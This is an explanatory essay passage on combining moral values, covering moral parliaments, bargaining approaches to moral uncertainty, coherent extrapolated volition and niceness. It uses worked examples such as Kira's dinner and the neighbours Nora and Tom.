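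A joint verdict can differ from private ones even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose each of five people independently has a 60% chance of accepting an act. If they vote, a majority will accept it about 68% of the time. So the private judgements people make afterwards are a better test of whether they learned anything from each other.

Even if the shift had lasted, it would have brought people closer to a moral truth only if the utilitarian answers were true, which the experiment couldn't test. The effect on anxiety doesn't settle this either. If anxiety had stopped people from thinking clearly about how many lives were at stake, their calmer judgements might be closer to what they would think on reflection. But the anxiety might have come from a proper reluctance to harm someone, which being with others made easier to ignore. To find out which, the participants would have to learn why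 they had changed their answers and ask whether they still endorsed the change.

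## Moral parliaments and joint reflection

A conversation can change someone's values without showing whether they have improved. Two proposals describe a more orderly way to combine values as part of finding out what to value. In a moral parliament, a person who can't decide between moral theories imagines delegates for each theory bargaining over what she should do. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a powerful machine would work out what people would want after much more reflection and act on the wishes they turned out to share.

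### Delegates for each theory

Bostrom (2009), who developed the moral parliament with Toby Ord, presented it as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the idea with Kira's dinner. Kira would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She is unsure which of four moral theories is true:

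| Theory | Kira's credence | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrates' welfare counts too, but clams' doesn't | 30% | Linguine |
| All animals' welfare counts | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats the pie, though she is 60% confident that this is wrong. If she picks the dinner most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does, by averaging how good each option is on each theory, weighted by credence. It probably favours curry, because the harm to a pig or to clams matters more on some theories than Kira's pleasure does on any. But it requires a common scale for comparing value across theories. It also allows a very unlikely theory to determine the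 choice if the stakes on that theory are high enough, as they might be if the theory held that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person.

A parliament avoids both problems, because a theory's power depends only on its number of delegates. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a small party's votes are worth bargaining for. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so Kira never has to act on an unlucky draw. Real politicians would soon discover this, but the delegates are imaginary, so they can be assumed not to.

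Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would most plausibly choose curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But the 40 delegates for human welfare seem to have little reason to agree. Curry is their last choice, so they would prefer any lottery in which another dinner might win. If they think linguine is nearly as good as pie, they have more reason to settle on linguine, which 50 other delegates also accept. They would vote for curry only in return for a concession on another issue.

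### A trade across two issues

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula, the Nash bargaining solution, with each theory's gain raised to the power of the person's credence in that theory. In one of their examples, Jenny gives equal credence to common-sense morality and to total utilitarianism, the view that she should produce as much wellbeing as possible. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people.

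| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian rating | Common-sense rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions separately, the formula tells her to toss a fair coin for each, and both sides can expect a rating of 0. If she takes them together, each side can give way on the issue it cares less about. Suppose both would get −10 if the talks failed. Letting two die and funding extinction work then scores

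(9 + 10)^0.5 × (9 + 10)^0.5 = 19

while a coin toss between the two sides' favourites scores 10. This compromise remains the best choice as long as Jenny gives each theory a credence of at least 5%.

So the answer depends on how she bundles her decisions, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard as a problem. She can't put every decision of her life to one vote, but if she takes them one at a time, she may make a series of choices that is worse on every theory. Averaging the ratings gives the same answer either way, if she has a common scale.

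Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma. Their parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three equally sized parties rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so Kira could end up like Francene with her holiday tickets.

Newberry and Ord argue that some parliaments could choose a compromise that no weighted average would pick. For example, the compromise might give each side 0.4 points when the only other options give one side 1 point and the other nothing. But the delegates would also reject this compromise under Newberry and Ord's own voting rule, a lottery from which two equal sides would each expect 0.5 points.

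The bargaining formula also needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails, but there is no fact about what that outcome would be for the theories in Jenny's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst outcome for each theory and a lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to Jenny's credence in that theory.

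In another of their examples, James is unsure whether to give to the poor or to animals. If he has 60% credence in a theory that favours the poor and 40% in one that favours animals, and value rises in proportion to spending, the formula can yield a 60–40 split of his money. Many people in his position do want to split their donations. But a weighted coin toss for the whole sum scores just as highly under the formula, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that these people would be equally happy to toss the coin. In 2019 they tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one way of averaging, but they leave the comparison open in the published version of their paper.

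*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a variant that gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, so that the theories' representatives trade like property owners. One critic replied that such a division should be the conclusion of an argument about moral uncertainty rather than its starting point.

### Seats for other people's theories

Nora could convene a parliament too. Suppose she is 70% confident that she should keep her plot for birds and 30% confident that she should grow food for hungry families. The first view gets 70 delegates and the second gets 30. She might wonder whether the second view should get more delegates because Tom holds it.

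If Tom's opinion is evidence, it should first change her credence. If he is 80% confident of his view and she treats him as a peer, she moves to 55%, and his view gets 55 delegates. If she then added more delegates because Tom holds that view, she would be counting the same evidence twice. Tom may also have something to offer, such as letting birds nest on his damp plot. The delegates for the birds can then vote to accept his offer, and he doesn't need a seat to make it.

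Nora might instead think that fairness requires her to give weight to what her neighbours want, whether or not they are right. This is itself a moral view, so it already has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Evidence, trade and fairness can all influence her parliament without giving anyone else's theory more seats than her credence in it warrants. If she were certain that only birds mattered, every delegate would represent that view. A person who wants to give other people's theories extra seats needs a reason from outside the parliament, such as a binding agreement with those people.

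### Growing up farther together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004 as a goal for a machine powerful enough to decide humanity's future. He asked what people would want if they knew more and had "grown up farther together". Carlsmith (2024) explains in *Being nicer than Clippy* that the machine would do what idealised versions of people alive now would want it to do, to the extent that they would want the same things.

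Some readers think this means the machine should work out each person's idealised values separately and then combine them. The phrase about growing up together suggests that people would also influence each other while they reflected. A third possibility is to merge people's present values and let the merged agent reflect.

Suppose Nora gives birds 70% of the weight in her values and families 30%, while Tom gives birds 10% and families 90%, measured on a scale they have both agreed on. Suppose also that anyone who reflects drops any concern with less than a third of the total weight, perhaps because it comes to seem like a passing sentiment. If they reflect together, they talk first, and each moves halfway towards their average of 40% for birds, which takes Nora to 55% and Tom to 25%.

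| Order | Nora's weight on birds after reflection | Tom's weight on birds after reflection | Joint weight on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect alone, then merge | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Merge, then reflect | – | – | 40% |
| Reflect together, then merge | 55% | 0% | 27.5% |

The order can change what the neighbours do, even when their starting values and the rule for dropping concerns stay the same. Suppose they inherit a field. A meadow would give birds 10 points of benefit, and a vegetable patch would give families 7. If their joint values put 50% of the weight on birds and the rest on families, the meadow scores 5 and the vegetable patch 3.5, so they choose the meadow. If birds get 40%, the meadow scores 4 and the vegetable patch 4.2, so they plant vegetables.

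Each order has advantages. People who reflect alone face no pressure from others, but they may never hear the reasons that would have moved them. If they merge first, they commit before anyone knows whose values reflection will favour. The merger may then preserve a concern that its owner would have dropped, as it does with Nora's concern for families. People who reflect together can correct each other's mistakes or simply become more alike. The proposal's wording favours reflecting together but doesn't show that the result would be closer to anyone's idealised values.

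The order of arguments can also matter. Suppose Nora starts at 50% for birds and hears two arguments, one for each cause, that each shift her by 20 percentage points. If she hears the argument for birds first, she moves to 70% and drops families. The second argument raises families to only 20%, so she drops them again. If she hears the arguments in the opposite order, she ends up caring only about families.

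One defender of CEV replied that people dislike their values depending on the order of arguments, so once they learned of the effect, they would keep reflecting until their values were stable. This would help if Nora decided to hear both arguments before dropping anything, since she would then stay at 50%. But caring only about birds and caring only about families are also stable under her rule, so stability alone doesn't determine which values she reaches.

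### Who belongs in the extrapolation?

The programmers of such a machine could extrapolate only their own values. Yudkowsky thinks they should include everyone's. According to Carlsmith, his reasons include that the programmers should be fair, act as they would want others to act in their place, and not behave as though fate had appointed them to decide humanity's future. One participant in a discussion of CEV added the practical reason that if the first team to build the machine could leave out everyone else's values, teams would race to finish first and make more mistakes.

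These reasons raise a puzzle, which Carlsmith discusses in a note to *Being nicer than Clippy*. If the programmers' own idealised values include fairness, a machine that followed only those values would be fair to everyone anyway. If they don't, including everyone would be a mistake by the programmers' own standards. Carlsmith replies that some choices can't be undone. Suppose your mother is drowning, and instead of saving her you ask a genie what you should do. By the time the genie tells you to save her, she has drowned. Likewise, programmers who seize control of the world to find out whether they should may already have violated the values they were asking about. People who take power whenever they think they can get away with it are also hard to trust or cooperate with.

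Including everyone also has drawbacks. In *CEV*, Tomasik would welcome a reasonable extrapolation of his own values but not of humanity's. Some people want to spread life through the universe no matter how much suffering results, and some want unbelievers to suffer forever. He hopes better information would change some of these wishes. But people who have thought hard about abortion still disagree, and he expects other conflicts to remain after reflection too.

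Someone must also decide how much agreement the machine needs before it acts. If everyone must agree, a few people who think death is good for us could stop it from extending anyone's life. If only 99% must agree, they could agree to harm the other 1%. Some defenders expect that people would at least agree to leave each other alone. A critic answered that many people today want to convert others or control how they live. The critic added that if we knew reflection would change their minds, we could simply program the machine to protect everyone's freedom.

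Counting how strongly people feel can protect a victim from a small majority but not from a large one. If each tormentor would gain 1 point and the victim would lose 1,000, adding up the points rules out the torment only if there are fewer than 1,000 tormentors.

Tomasik also asks why only living humans should count. Animals, the dead, people who might have been born and paperclip maximisers all have some claim to be included, and whoever decides which to include builds their own values into the result. One commenter hoped that animals would be protected even if only humans counted, because most people care about animals more than their buying habits suggest. Another replied that hundreds of organisations worked to preserve wild habitats and almost none to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

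Yudkowsky has worried about giving animals a direct say. A wasp that lays its eggs inside living hosts might want to do the same to everyone if someone made it intelligent. He has the same worry about humans, since many of them might want suffering slaves. Carlsmith thinks such wishes are a reason to exclude particular aims but not whole species. He thinks the reasons for including all of humanity plausibly extend to peaceful machines that matter morally, if people already share the world with them. A commenter preferred to keep resources under human control until we knew more, because we could always share them later. Carlsmith pointed out that the programmers could use the same argument to put off sharing with the rest of humanity.

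Tomasik has since become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV. He still fears its possible conclusions, but he accepts that people who cooperate give up some of what they want so that they don't end up with nothing.

### Merging within one person

The objection that a merger dilutes Nora's values seems to assume that she has a single, undiluted set. Some participants in discussions of CEV denied that anyone does. If her values depend on her experiences, then different courses of reflection would produce different versions of her, and someone would have to merge these before she had one set of idealised values. People also have competing motives at any moment. On this view, nobody can finish reflecting alone before starting to merge.

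If half of the ways Nora might reflect would lead her to give birds 70% of the weight and the other half would lead her to give them 10%, the average is 40%, the same figure she would get by merging her present values with Tom's. In that case it is hard to say that Tom has diluted her values, because she had not settled on a balance between them.

But merging with others can still dilute values that were already a mixture. If Nora would give birds about 70% after nearly any course of reflection, a merger that reduces this to 40% is a loss for her. A merger with strangers can also bring in values that no reflection of hers would lead to, whereas merging her possible selves combines only values she might have come to hold.

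One participant made the related point that a person has already decided, at least roughly, which impulses belong to her, and that these may include her own fears but not a stranger's. The reply was that few people have consistently endorsed any one combination of their motives. If so, the argument that there is no pure self is strongest for people whose values are unsettled, who also have the least to lose from merging their values with others'.

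### Niceness

Some people's values may already give weight to what others want. Carlsmith describes niceness as being directly responsive to the preferences of the agents one deals with. If aliens don't want us to kill them, that in itself is a reason not to, even if their values differ from ours and they can't do anything for us. A nice person also treats them with respect and helps them on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice.

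If Nora is nice in this sense, she gives some weight to Tom's boxes of vegetables because he wants them, and in doing so she acts on her own values rather than diluting them. How far this answers the objection depends on how much weight she gives the boxes.

After Tom found a way to drain his plot, the neighbours, whose merged values counted a pair of birds as 10 boxes, planted both plots and got 130 boxes and no birds. If each had gone back to their own plot, Nora would have had 2 pairs of birds and Tom 80 boxes. Suppose that in Nora's own values a pair counts as 1 and a box counts as c because Tom wants it. By those values, the merger is worth 130c and separate gardens are worth 2 + 80c.

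| Value of a box to Nora (c) | Merger | Separate gardens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 10 |

If a box is worth a tenth of a pair to Nora, the merged function is the same as her own, and she loses nothing by following it. If a box is worth a fiftieth of a pair, she still cares about what Tom wants, but merging leaves her worse off. The dividing line is 0.04 of a pair. Niceness therefore answers the dilution objection only if Nora already gives enough weight to Tom's wishes.

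A merger can also count Tom's values twice. If Nora already values a box at a tenth of a pair for his sake, and they then combine her whole function with his on the old terms, a pair will count as 5 boxes instead of 10. This gives Tom's values more weight than her niceness supports.

Niceness is also directed at the person rather than the cause. If Tom lost interest in the food bank and took up growing tulips, niceness would give Nora the same kind of reason to help with the tulips, and no reason to keep growing vegetables. If she had merged her values with his, she would still keep growing the vegetables.

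Carlsmith thinks we should limit how much weight we give people's preferences. He rejects preference utilitarianism, which aims only at satisfying everyone's preferences, partly because it would make sadists' wishes count. That view appeals to people who don't want to impose their will on the world. Much of what Carlsmith means by niceness is respect for boundaries, which, like Critch's norms, restricts what Nora may do but gives her no reason to merge.

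Carlsmith tests these limits by imagining a group of people whose favourite hobby is making paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. Other people have no more right to stop this than to stop stamp collecting, even if they find it wasteful. Then the group slowly becomes the richest and most powerful in the world by fair means, and plans to turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips while leaving everyone else ample room. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property. He would not use violence against the paperclip makers merely because their values differ from his, but he would still want people who care about joy, love and beauty to have enough power to preserve them.
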